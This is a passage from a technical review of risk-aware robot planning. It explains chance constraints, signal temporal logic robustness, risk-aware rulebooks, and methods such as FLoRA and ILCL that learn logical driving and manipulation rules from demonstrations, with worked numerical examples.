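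Even these figures apply only if nobody has removed failures from the dataset. Constraint learning usually assumes that every demonstration is safe. If someone removes the failures to meet this assumption, the dataset no longer shows how often the driver crashed.

The distance people keep from obstacles might reveal their tolerance for risk with far less data. If people plan like the robot, the margin formula can be solved for δ using that distance. Keeping 0.465 m from a wall implies a δ of 1% if the standard deviation σ of their position error is 0.2 m. But the same distance implies a δ of about 0.0002% if σ is 0.1 m, and 6% if σ is 0.3 m. People may also keep their distance out of politeness, without considering risk.

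A constraint learner observes only the line that people stay behind, so it can't distinguish the wall from the safety margin they leave. If it treats that line as the edge of the unsafe set, a chance-constrained planner will add a second margin and keep the robot 0.93 m from the wall. Recording the same people with different position errors, for example in good and poor light, could show whether they are leaving a margin. If their distance from the wall doubles when σ doubles, that distance is probably a safety margin. This test assumes that people know their own position errors and keep the same risk tolerance, which none of these experiments tested.

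A measured failure rate would still describe how often people fail, which may be more often than they would accept from a machine. A hospital could require its delivery robot to collide no more often than its porters do, but it would have to choose that standard itself.

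## Can formal specifications replace hand-made constraints and costs?

A hospital that already knows how its delivery robot should behave can write the rules as a formal specification instead of having an algorithm infer them from its porters' behavior. A planner can then search for a trajectory that satisfies the specification. But someone still has to choose the numbers in the rules and, usually, decide what should happen when two rules conflict.

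### One driving rule in two logics

Suppose a city requires delivery vehicles to drive at no more than 3 m/s whenever a pedestrian is within 10 m.

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) deals with statements that are either true or false at each moment. Let "near" mean that a pedestrian is within 10 m, and "slow" that the speed is at most 3 m/s. The rule is then

always ( near ⇒ slow )

where the arrow means "if … then". LTL also has operators for "next", "eventually" and "until". In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) combine them to describe a robot that patrols a building. For example, "always eventually kitchen" means that the robot must keep returning to the kitchen.

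LTL can express the order of events but not their timing in seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds time limits and works directly with measured quantities. If d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres and v the speed in metres per second, the rule for a three-second drive is

always[0, 3] ( d > 10 or v ≤ 3 )

because "if near, then slow" means the same as "far or slow".

STL also gives each trajectory a *robustness*, a number that says by how much it satisfies or violates the formula. For a single condition, robustness is the distance from the threshold, so it is d − 10 for the first condition and 3 − v for the second. "And" takes the minimum of its parts and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. The robustness of the driving rule is therefore

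min over t of max( d − 10, 3 − v )

Suppose a car brakes as it approaches a pedestrian who is standing still:

| Time | Distance d | Speed v | d − 10 | 3 − v | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 17 m | 6 m/s | 7 | −3 | 7 |
| 1 s | 12 m | 4 m/s | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 s | 8.75 m | 2.5 m/s | −1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 s | 6.5 m | 2 m/s | −3.5 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.5, so the car obeys the rule at all four times. But if it brakes steadily between 1 s and 2 s, it is still going at 3.16 m/s when it comes within 10 m, and the robustness over continuous time is −0.11. Writing a rule in logic doesn't prevent the car from breaking it between time steps.

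The robustness value also depends on the choice of units, because calculating it involves comparing metres with metres per second. With speeds in km/h, the same four rows give a robustness of 1.8. The sign is the same, so the trajectory still satisfies the specification, but a planner that maximises robustness may choose a different one.

### Where to put the probability

When positions and speeds are uncertain, there may be no plan that is certain to satisfy the rule. One approach puts a chance constraint on each condition and leaves the rest of the logic unchanged. Sadigh and Kapoor did this in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2016), and Jha and colleagues proposed a similar *chance-constrained temporal logic* in 2018.

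The wording of a rule matters more when distances are uncertain. Suppose "near" means within 10 m, "far" means beyond 10 m, and the estimated distance has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. "If the pedestrian is near with at least 99% probability, drive slowly" requires slow driving only when the estimated distance is below 9.53 m. "Unless the pedestrian is far with at least 99% probability, drive slowly" requires it below 10.47 m. The two rules are equivalent without uncertainty, but here they differ over a strip almost a metre wide, where only the second requires the vehicle to be cautious and drive slowly.

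Limits on single conditions also don't determine the probability of obeying the whole rule. If the car is far enough away with 95% probability and slow enough with 95% probability, and the errors are independent, it meets at least one condition, and so obeys the rule, with 99.75% probability. Yet neither condition alone meets a 99% limit. "Always" has the opposite problem, because every step can meet its limit while the risk of a violation at some step is much higher, as with the per-step bounds discussed earlier.

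The alternative is to apply the probability, or another measure of risk, to the whole formula. In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) treat robustness as a random quantity and measure the risk that it is low. They argue that the probability of satisfying a formula doesn't show how narrowly a system satisfies it. In their example of a robot that makes two deliveries while avoiding two regions, one trajectory has a robustness of 0.01 and another 0.25. Both satisfy the formula, but a small disturbance could make the first violate it.

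Their method works with value at risk, CVaR (the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes), or any other measure that never rates a larger loss as less risky. The loss is the robustness with its sign reversed, so limiting its value at risk to zero is essentially a chance constraint on the whole formula. The researchers simulated 100,000 cases of an electrical circuit with an uncertain resistance. The voltage had to fall below a limit after two seconds, and in 90% of the cases it did so with at least 0.38 to spare.

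The method needs no model of the errors, but it needs many recorded or simulated trajectories. At 95% confidence, the general formula that Lindemann and colleagues use gives no finite limit on the worst 1% of outcomes with fewer than about 18,400 trajectories. For CVaR over the worst 1%, shrinking the safety allowance to a tenth of the range of possible robustness values takes about 205,000 trajectories. Showing only that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 trajectories, if none of them violates the specification.

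### One line for a person, hundreds for a solver

A common way to plan with STL is to compile the formula into a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables represent the logical choices. Raman, Donzé and colleagues described such an encoding in *Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014). For the driving rule, each time step t gets a variable fₜ for "far" and a variable sₜ for "slow", with

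dₜ − 10 ≥ −M(1 − fₜ)

3 − vₜ ≥ −M(1 − sₜ)

fₜ + sₜ ≥ 1

where M is a large number, as before. The last line requires at least one of the two conditions to hold.

This is still too simple, because being more than 10 m from a person means being outside a circle, which a linear inequality cannot express. The circle can be replaced by an octagon drawn around it, with the car required to be beyond at least one of the eight sides. At the octagon's corners, the rule then starts to apply at 10.8 m instead of 10 m. With five pedestrians and twenty steps, this takes 5 × 8 × 20 = 800 variables for distance and 20 for speed, which makes the problem for this one-line rule about as large as the one for the room with ten cabinets.

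Nesting one operator inside another adds more variables and inequalities. For example, "at some point, stay at the door for five steps" has 16 possible starting times in a twenty-step plan. If the area at the door is a rectangle, the encoding needs 36 yes-or-no variables and 161 inequalities. The room can also be described in one line of logic, "always avoid every cabinet", but that line compiles to the same 800 inequalities as before. A specification is shorter to write and easier to check for omissions, but the solver does about the same amount of work.

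LTL planners often compile the formula into an *automaton* instead, a state machine that tracks how much of the task is done based on which statements are true at each step. The planner then searches over every combination of the robot's position, the state of its surroundings and the state of the automaton. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* reports 720 to 2,880 combinations for three traffic scenes on a coarse grid, and planning times of 15 to 60 ms. Halving the width of the grid cells would roughly quadruple the number of positions.

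### Temporal logic on a robot with random errors

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid both the yes-or-no variables and the division of risk among conditions. They require the probability of satisfying the whole formula to be at least 1 − δ, and meet this requirement in three steps:

1. Design a feedback controller that pulls the robot back towards its planned path.
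2. Calculate a tube around the path that contains the robot's whole actual trajectory with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
3. Tighten every condition in the formula by the size of the tube, and find a path that satisfies the tightened formula.

If the car's position stays within 0.6 m of the plan and its speed within 0.3 m/s, the plan must satisfy a tightened driving rule for a stationary pedestrian, "always at least 10.6 m away or at most 2.7 m/s". The proof works through the formula from the inside out. If the plan satisfies a tightened condition, the car satisfies the original condition as long as it stays in the tube. The operators "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" preserve this relationship.

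All the risk comes from a single event, leaving the tube, so adding another rule or pedestrian doesn't widen the margins. Under Boole's inequality it would, because δ would be divided among more conditions. With a single tube, however, the planner can't move risk to where it is useful, because every condition's margin is based on that tube.

The simulations used a 0.1% risk bound and 10,000 runs per task. The first task was to visit three regions in order within eight seconds while avoiding an obstacle. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied the formula for the method, for the same planner without tightening, and for a planner that ignores the errors but replans at every step.

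| System | No tightening | Replanning at every step | Tightened formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving on a plane | 0.2% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Simple car | 2.6% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 34.6% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 50.0% | 77.6% | 100% |

The figures in the first column are low, as expected for plans that run along the boundaries of what the formula allows. The 100% figures support the 0.1% bound, and even a 0.03% bound at 95% confidence, so the method is more cautious than the user asked for. A four-legged robot also completed its task in all 50 trials, but those trials alone would support a bound of only about 6%.

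Ma and colleagues also compared their margins with those of two earlier methods on a linear system, where those methods apply. The earlier methods needed wider margins as the number of time steps grew, while the tube, which covers continuous time, stayed the same width. The planned path may still violate the tightened formula between time steps, because the optimiser checks it only every 0.05 or 0.1 s. The proof also assumes that the feedback always shrinks errors, but the researchers design the controllers from a linear approximation near the plan. As in most of the earlier tests, the simulated errors came from the distribution the planner assumed.

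The planner can handle a quadrotor because it uses a general-purpose solver for smooth problems. The solver may return a path that is only locally optimal, or miss a solution that exists. The formula also didn't replace the hand-made cost. The researchers chose control effort as the cost, and the planner minimized it among the paths that satisfied the formula.

### Priorities instead of weights

A formula can also be impossible to satisfy in traffic. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m in front of a car travelling at 8 m/s, the car will break the 3 m/s rule whatever it does. It should then break the least important rules by as little as possible.

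Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced *rulebooks* for this purpose in 2019. Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory obeys the rule. The scores can use different units, such as metres outside the lane or the squared speed of a collision. The designer ranks the rules by priority instead of weighting them, and may leave some pairs unranked, such as a rule against damaging property and a rule against harming animals.

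Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule on which A scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which A scores better. Collisions and lane crossings can be compared without weights, because any improvement on the collision rule outweighs any amount of lane crossing. If neither of two rules has priority over the other, and A scores better on one and B on the other, neither trajectory is preferred, and the choice between them needs another criterion. A weighted sum would rank them even if the weights were arbitrary.

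A rulebook can rank trajectories only after the event, when it is known what the pedestrians did. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends it to planning. Each rule r gets its own risk measure ρ and its own threshold γ, and the score of a planned trajectory τ becomes

max( ρ(violation of r by τ) − γ, 0 )

The risk measure can be the expected violation, the worst case, value at risk or conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it can differ from rule to rule. The violation is random because other people's reactions are uncertain, and its distribution may depend on what the car does.

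Wongpiromsarn proves that these preferences cannot form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The new scores depend only on the planned trajectory and are never negative, so they form an ordinary rulebook, for which Censi and colleagues had already proved the result. To see why it holds, suppose A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, and take any rule on which A scores worse than C. Among this rule and all those above it, choose a highest one on which the three scores are not all equal. A can't score worse than B on the chosen rule, because the three scores are equal on every higher rule, so none of those could make up for it. B can't score worse than C for the same reason. A therefore scores better than C on the chosen rule, which must then be higher than the first. Since there is such a rule above every rule on which A scores worse than C,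 A is at least as good as C, and C can't be strictly better than A.

### Four ways to pass a group of pedestrians

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road, with people on the pavement 25 m ahead. There is a 0.1% probability that someone will step into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows at all, that adds 0.9 percentage points, because people think it is giving way, and braking harder than 3 m/s² adds another 1 percentage point.

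The highest-priority rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, scored by the square of the collision speed. The next is to stay in the lane, scored in metres. Keeping up with traffic and passenger comfort rank below both, with no order between them.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if they do | Expected collision score | Lane | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
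| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gentle braking makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so its expected score is almost eight times that of continuing. A planner that treated pedestrians as random noise, unaffected by the car, would not account for this.

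Each of the four trajectories is best under some choice of risk measure and threshold. If the collision rule is a chance constraint that allows a 0.1% probability of collision, the car keeps going. If the rule allows any less, it rules out both keeping going and braking gently. The car then brakes hard if the lane threshold is below 1 m and moves over if it is 1 m or more.

The method chooses gentle braking if the collision rule uses the worst case with a threshold of at least 175 but below 225, and the lane threshold is below 1 m. Under that collision threshold, hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h is acceptable and at 54 km/h is unacceptable. Few people would agree to the threshold if it were described this way, which is some evidence for Wongpiromsarn's claim that the method makes such decisions easier to explain.

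The example also has two less attractive results. With a lane threshold below 1 m and a strict collision rule, the car makes an emergency stop beside every group of people on a pavement, because no amount of discomfort or delay from stopping justifies moving over by a metre. With a lane threshold of 1 m and a collision rule that allows a 0.1% risk, driving straight on and moving over both score zero on every rule, so the rulebook ranks a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone at 54 km/h equal to no chance at all. A designer could fix this by adding a second, lower-priority collision rule with a threshold of zero.

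The example uses four trajectories and four scenarios with invented probabilities, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it. It also has no oncoming traffic, although Wongpiromsarn says it was inspired by a real incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

Finding the best of all possible trajectories is harder than ranking four. Wongpiromsarn notes that existing rulebook algorithms apply only if every rule uses the expected violation and the scores add up along the trajectory. The intended practical use is to rank a few candidates from several planners, as the scoring programs described earlier do.

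### Prices for broken rules

*Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, from 2024, combines logic with weights. Experts give each kind of violation a cost, and the risk of a plan is

E[ Σ γᵗ · cost of the violation at step t ]

where γ = 0.8 makes later violations count for less. The planner maximises a similarly discounted chance of reaching the destination while keeping the risk below a threshold.

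In one simulated scene, roadworks block the car's lane, so it can't reach its destination without breaking a rule. The costs are 5 for entering the roadworks, 3 for the pavement and 1 for the opposite lane, so the car goes around through the opposite lane. A rulebook with the same order of priority would give the same route, but the two methods can give different results when outcomes are uncertain. A 50% chance of entering the roadworks has an expected cost of 2.5, which is less than the cost of 3 for certainly driving on the pavement. Under a rulebook that ranks the roadworks first and uses expected violations with a threshold of zero, the car would take the pavement.

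In another scene, where hitting a pedestrian has a cost of 8, the threshold determines whether the car stops. As the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1 and then 5, the car stops closer to the crossing. At 10, it hits the pedestrian. If a collision counts once, its cost cannot exceed 8, so a threshold of 10 permits a collision even when it is certain to happen.

No single threshold worked for harder scenes, such as a left turn across traffic. A low threshold left the planner with no feasible plan in risky moments, and a high one made the car aggressive in quiet moments. The method therefore uses a soft threshold of 1, which the planner may exceed at a penalty, and a hard threshold of 2. If one combines the costs from both scenes, the discount makes hitting a pedestrian ten steps from now count as 8 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.86, less than entering the opposite lane immediately. The car replans as it drives, so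 the collision counts for more as it gets closer, but by then there may be fewer ways to avoid it.

### What people still have to choose

Of the four inputs in the first section, formal specifications help most with the unsafe set, because they can describe order, deadlines and conditions, which a list of rectangles can't. They don't supply the uncertainty model. In the 2024 method, experts also set the probabilities of the car's movements and labelled the map by hand. Someone still has to set the risk bound, which is δ in Ma and colleagues' planner and a threshold for each rule in a risk-aware rulebook. A rulebook replaces the weights in the cost, but someone has to choose the order of priority and, for each rule, a violation score and a risk measure.

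So formal specifications mostly don't remove the work of making constraints and costs by hand. The case that they make the choices easier for non-specialists to check is more convincing. A city councillor can object that 3 m/s is too slow for a street where people are always on the pavement, or that the rule should ignore people behind a fence, but would find it hard to object to a weight of 0.1 on speed in a sum of twelve features. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could publish a rulebook for judging what happened after an incident, and that a manufacturer could use the same rules for planning, with risk measures added.

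### Translating plain language into logic

Few regulators write temporal logic, so people have built tools that translate for them. Tumova and colleagues mention one from 2010 that accepts structured English and another from 2013 with a graphical interface. They also report growing interest in using large language models to translate ordinary sentences into LTL or STL, including work by Wang and colleagues (2025) that gives guarantees on the translation's correctness.

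A translation can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Tumova and colleagues give a formula for a robot that must, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor. The printed formula expresses this requirement as "not always epoxy", which only forbids the robot from staying on the epoxy forever. It should be "always not epoxy". If experts can miss this mistake in a tutorial, a user who can't read the logic is unlikely to notice it in a language model's output.

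The chance of an error also grows with the length of the specification. If a model translates each rule correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it would translate a set of twenty rules without error only 36% of the time. A planner would satisfy a wrong formula just as reliably as the right one, and its risk bound would apply to whichever formula it was given.

One safeguard is to show people what a formula allows. A program can look for a trajectory that satisfies one candidate translation but violates another, then ask the user whether that trajectory is acceptable. For the patrol robot, it might show a path that crosses the epoxy once on the way to the kitchen. Most people could answer without knowing formal logic.

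## What happens when logical rules are themselves fitted to demonstrations?

Someone chose the 10 m and the 3 m/s in the city's rule for delivery vehicles. A compromise between writing rules and learning from people leaves such numbers blank:

always ( d > a or v ≤ b )

As before, d is the distance to the pedestrian and v is the speed. People supply the form of the rule, and an algorithm finds the values of a and b that best fit recorded driving. Some methods also learn how the rules connect, and others search for the whole formula.

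### Filling in the blanks

A formula's robustness (the margin by which a trajectory satisfies it) comes from a chain of subtractions, minimums and maximums. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020) devised a systematic way to turn this chain into a *computation graph*, the structure that programs use to train neural networks. A program can then work backwards through the graph to find how a small change to the value in each blank would change the robustness.

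For the braking car in the previous section, the robustness is 0.5 because the car's smallest margin below the limit is 0.5 m/s, at 2 s. Raising b by 0.1 raises the robustness by 0.1, while a small change in a has no effect. The robustness is a minimum, which depends on only one of its inputs, so the other three moments contribute nothing to training.

Programs therefore often use a smooth minimum, such as −(1/k) · ln Σ exp(−k·rₜ), where rₜ is the value at time t and k is a constant that someone has to choose. The car's four values are 7, 2, 0.5 and 1. With k = 10, the smooth minimum is 0.499, very close to the true minimum of 0.5. With k = 1, the other values lower the result to −0.105, which wrongly counts the trajectory as a violation.

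LogicRiskNet, which Li and colleagues proposed for learning a risk measure, is also built from temporal-logic formulas that describe how a safe agent behaves. The network monitors the other agents around the robot and produces a risk value, which the planner takes into account along with its other aims. *Inverse optimal control*, as control engineers call inverse reinforcement learning, then adjusts the network's parameters until the planner's trajectories resemble the expert's. Because the network follows the formulas, a person can inspect the fitted parameters to see which kinds of risk mattered to the expert.

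*Differentiable Logic Layer for Rule Guided Trajectory Prediction* (Li, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier network that uses formulas for a different purpose. An ordinary predictor first guesses where a vehicle will go, and a logic layer then adjusts the guess to improve its robustness under the traffic rules.

Li and colleagues tested LogicRiskNet on a dataset of real driving and report that its plans accurately mimic the experts' handling of risk. This doesn't show that the plans are safe, because a planner that accurately imitates drivers who follow too closely will also follow too closely. People still write the formulas, and nothing in the training limits the probability of a collision. The journal article on the logic monitor, *Learning an interpretable logic monitor for risk-aware and socially-compliant trajectory planning*, appeared in November 2025, and its title adds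 social compliance as an aim.

### A threshold or a weight?

Fitting a rule's threshold and weight together brings back the ambiguity of learned costs. Suppose a driver moves over by x metres to pass a cyclist. The total cost is x²/2 for moving over, plus a risk term of w for every metre by which x falls short of a threshold a. This total is lowest when x equals w or a, whichever is smaller, so different pairs of w and a can produce the same x.

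If the driver moves over by 1 m, there are two possible explanations. The driver may consider 1 m sufficient, so a = 1 and w could be anything from 1 upwards. Or the driver may want far more room but not think it worth the trouble, so w = 1 and a could be 3. On a wider road where the penalty for moving over is half as large, the driver would still move over by 1 m under the first explanation, but by 2 m under the second. Recordings from both roads would therefore distinguish the two explanations, but no number of recordings from the first road alone would.

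### Letting data connect the rules

Xiong and colleagues' FLoRA learns thresholds and the logical connections between conditions. People supply the conditions, called *predicates*, which can be true or false. Of the 83 predicates, 63 describe the situation, such as whether the lane bends sharply, and 20 describe the car's plan, such as whether its acceleration is comfortable. Xiong and colleagues wrote them with help from a large language model and checked the final versions by hand.

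Each predicate returns a number between −1 and 1. Its sign indicates whether the condition is true, and its size indicates confidence. For the comfort predicate, this number is tanh(m), where m is the smallest gap between a learned threshold and the plan's peak acceleration in each direction. A plan that stays 0.5 m/s² below its tightest threshold scores 0.46, but this score is not a probability.

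The network combines the predicates in three kinds of layer:

1. A temporal layer applies "always" or "eventually" to each predicate, or leaves it unchanged.
2. A propositional layer forms every possible pair of predicates, decides whether to negate each one, and joins each pair with "and" or "or".
3. An aggregation layer joins all the pairs into one formula, again with "and" or "or".

During training, each choice is a weighted blend of the options, so the weights can change gradually. After training, a program keeps the option with the largest weight for each choice and simplifies the result into if–then rules. With the full set of predicates, this produced 124 rules.

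The network's weighted blend of "and" and "or" can disagree with the rule extracted for people to read. Suppose a plan scores 0.8 for staying in its lane and −0.3 for keeping a safe distance. "And" takes the lower score, −0.3, and "or" takes the higher, 0.8. If the network gives "and" a weight of 55%, the extracted rule requires both conditions, so the plan fails. But the blended score is 0.195, which is positive, so the plan passes. The difference disappears only when the weights are close to 0 or 100%.

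### Learning from correct driving only

FLoRA learns rules that give high scores to demonstrations of good driving. The easiest way to do that is to learn a rule that is always true, such as "comfortable or not comfortable". To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues tighten every threshold by a small amount, α, at each training step and shift the aggregation layer towards "and" by another amount, β. In their car-following tests, removing either adjustment made every learned rule trivial, while the chosen settings produced no trivial rules in ten runs.

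FLoRA argues that these pressures remove only false shortcuts, because the demonstrations keep reinforcing the genuine rules. This is plausible for the connections between rules but less so for the thresholds. Suppose there is one comfort rule and every demonstration peaks at 1 m/s². With FLoRA's learning rate and ordinary gradient steps, the threshold would settle at 2.8 m/s², where the pull of the demonstrations balances the tightening. If α were ten times smaller, it would settle at 4.0 m/s². FLoRA's optimiser rescales its steps and trains many rules together, so its real thresholds will differ, but the choice of α still affects how strict they are.

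The fitted comfort thresholds were nevertheless sensible, at 3% to 11% below values from a study of passengers. The threshold for acceleration to the right was the least reliable, averaging 0.95 m/s² over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.51 m/s². Xiong and colleagues attribute such variation to differences between places, such as Boston's narrow streets and Las Vegas's wide boulevards. Whatever the cause, training the network again could produce a very different threshold.

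Three rules appeared in almost every experiment:

- The car always stays in the drivable area.
- If the time to a possible collision is always safe, the ride is always comfortable.
- If the car exceeds the speed limit, it overtakes at some point.

The second rule allows hard braking only in an emergency, a sensible exception that a fixed limit on acceleration would miss. The third describes what drivers do, which may not be legal. A car could also satisfy it by speeding for nearly the whole four-second plan and overtaking at the end. Where overtaking was rare, the network sometimes learned a plain speed limit instead.

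### How much better are the learned rules?

Xiong and colleagues tested FLoRA in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one setting and react to the car in the second. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The "standard test set" in the table is the one originally used to evaluate the expert rules.

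| Scenarios | Expert rules, recorded traffic | Neural scorer, recorded traffic | FLoRA, recorded traffic | Expert rules, reacting traffic | Neural scorer, reacting traffic | FLoRA, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Standard test set | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Near pedestrians and cyclists | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
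| Following another car | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

FLoRA clearly outscored the neural scorer, but its overall score was only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than that of the expert rules. It scored higher than the expert rules on five of the nine scenario types with recorded traffic and six of the nine with reacting traffic. Near pedestrians and cyclists, it scored much higher than the expert rules with recorded traffic but slightly lower with reacting traffic.

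The expert rules and the candidate trajectories in this comparison both come from the same planner, PDM. When Xiong and colleagues used two other sources of candidates, FLoRA's lead grew to between 0.03 and 0.06, so its rules may transfer better to planners for which nobody has tuned the scoring. Having good candidates mattered more than either difference. Increasing their number from 3 to 15 raised FLoRA's own score from 0.81 to 0.92 in recorded traffic.

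Both training and testing assume that the scorer is given every other vehicle's true path for the next four seconds. A real car has to predict these paths. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 17 m, but a constant-speed prediction puts it 40 m ahead after four seconds, an error of 23 m. The assumption removes the uncertainty that a chance constraint is meant to handle, so there is no basis for bounding the probability of a collision. Even the recorded future may be wrong when traffic reacts, because the other cars can respond differently than they did in the recording.

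People also still choose the predicates, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that FLoRA can only find relationships between the ones it is given. If none of the 83 describes a child beside a parked ice-cream van, training cannot produce a rule for that situation. The researchers suggest using language models to propose more predicates and adding data from accidents.

### Keeping a chance constraint while learning from experts

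It is possible to imitate an expert and keep an explicit limit on probability. Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints*, extend maximum-entropy learning, which looks for the most random behaviour whose average features match the demonstrations. They add formulas whose basic conditions are chance constraints, for example

always ( Pr( within one square of the hole ) ≤ 0.1 )

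eventually ( Pr( at the target ) ≥ 0.9 )

People write these formulas, including the probabilities. The data determine how the robot behaves within them. The method directly learns a policy instead of first learning a reward. It works as follows:

1. Find the policy that best matches the demonstrations, ignoring the formula.
2. Use the known probabilities of each move to calculate where the robot could be at every step, and check the formula.
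3. If the policy violates it, add linear constraints that exclude this policy and others on the same side of a dividing line.
4. Find the best remaining policy and return to step 2.

Conditions that use only "and" or "always" need no yes-or-no variables, but those that use "or" or "eventually" do. The dividing lines only approximate the boundary between good and bad policies, so they may exclude some good ones. The approximation doesn't weaken the limits, because the algorithm does not stop until its policy passes the check in step 2.

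Kyriakis and colleagues tested the method on two small grids. In one, the robot sometimes slipped into the wrong square. The table shows each formula's robustness, and a negative value means the formula was violated.

| Formula | Imitation alone | Imitation with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the hole | −0.44 | 1.98 |
| Visit the target | −0.25 | 1.44 |
| Both | −0.23 | 1.07 |
| Avoid obstacles | −0.14 | 1.24 |
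| Reach either of two goals | −0.35 | 1.58 |
| Both | −0.25 | 1.21 |

Imitation alone violated every formula, and adding the formula corrected the violation each time. But the experiment provides little evidence about learning from people, because a program generated the expert trajectories on the second grid. The robot's moves there also had no random errors, so the only risk came from the policy's own randomness, which maximum-entropy learning encourages.

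The limit also applies to each step separately, not to the whole trip, and the calculation needs exact transition probabilities for every square and action, which are known for a grid but not for a street. Under those conditions, the method does keep a bound, because people set it and the demonstrations can't change it.

### Searching for the formula itself

A fixed form of rule may leave out the one that the experts were following. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, use a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best. Their method alternates between finding a formula and training a robot to exploit its loopholes:

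1. Start with many short formulas, such as "always x < θ" or "x < θ until y > θ", and fit the thresholds θ.
2. Score each formula by the share of the robot's earlier trajectories that it rejects. Give it zero if it rejects any demonstration, and deduct points for length.
3. Make new formulas by exchanging parts of the best ones and by adding, replacing or removing operators. Repeat the scoring.
4. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the best formula. Add its trajectories to the ones that the next formula should reject.

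This uses the same reasoning as learning constraints from detours, and a single faulty demonstration is enough to eliminate the correct formula.

In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue ones until within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method found nearly the same rule, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Only 1.3% of the trajectories that obeyed the learned rule broke the true one.

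A second task required visits to red, green and blue regions in that order. The learned formula looked similar, but a robot that starts in a red region satisfies it immediately, without visiting the green or blue ones. Of the trajectories that obeyed this formula, 18.5% broke the true rule, although Cho and colleagues don't say whether this loophole was the reason.

In the hardest task, a gripper had to insert a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact. The training holes were tilted by up to 10° and the test holes by 45° or 90°. The robot violated the true rule in 63.3% of the test runs. In an example where Cho and colleagues counted only runs that obeyed the learned formula, the rate was 11.2%. This suggests that most violations happened because the robot disobeyed its formula, not because the formula was wrong. The violations were usually small. Most competing methods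 did worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in nearly every new environment.

The method's problem statement allows no violations, a stricter limit than any positive δ, but the policy is trained with an adjustable penalty, which permits a violation if the reward is large enough. A 63.3% violation rate under a nominal limit of zero shows that a constraint in the problem statement guarantees little if the algorithm only approximates it. A real robot arm inserted pegs into holes at three new angles after about four hours of further training for each angle, but Cho and colleagues give no success rates. They also chose the reward and the measurements from which the formulas are built, such as the distance from the peg to the hole.

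Another approach gives a stronger guarantee about what the demonstrations imply. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* uses a mixed-integer program to fit a temporal-logic formula and a cost function together. If people fix the formula's structure, the program can give guaranteed conservative estimates of the regions that the formula's conditions refer to. This guarantee covers the regions' shape and depends on assumptions about how well the demonstrators performed the task, so a planner would still need an error model to bound the risk of a trip.

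### A risk score is not yet a probability

Training a planner to choose as people do mostly determines how it ranks trajectories. If two trajectories have learned risks of 0.02 and 0.04, changing these to 0.2 and 0.4 leads to the same choice, so observing that choice isn't enough to tell which pair, if either, matches the true collision probabilities. *DRIVE* (2025) learns "probabilistic soft constraints" from expert drivers, but a probability learned from how experts drive isn't necessarily the probability that a plan will end in a crash.

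*Calibration* would relate the network's scores to actual risk. This would mean carrying out many plans with a score near 0.02 and counting the failures. If 5 in 1,000 collide, a score of 0.02 corresponds to a risk of about 0.5%. Confirming a 1% limit separately for ten ranges of scores would take about 3,000 collision-free runs in total. The plans should be ones the planner selected, because choosing the lowest score favours trajectories whose risk the network underestimates. Since careful drivers almost never crash, most of the failures would have to come from a simulator.

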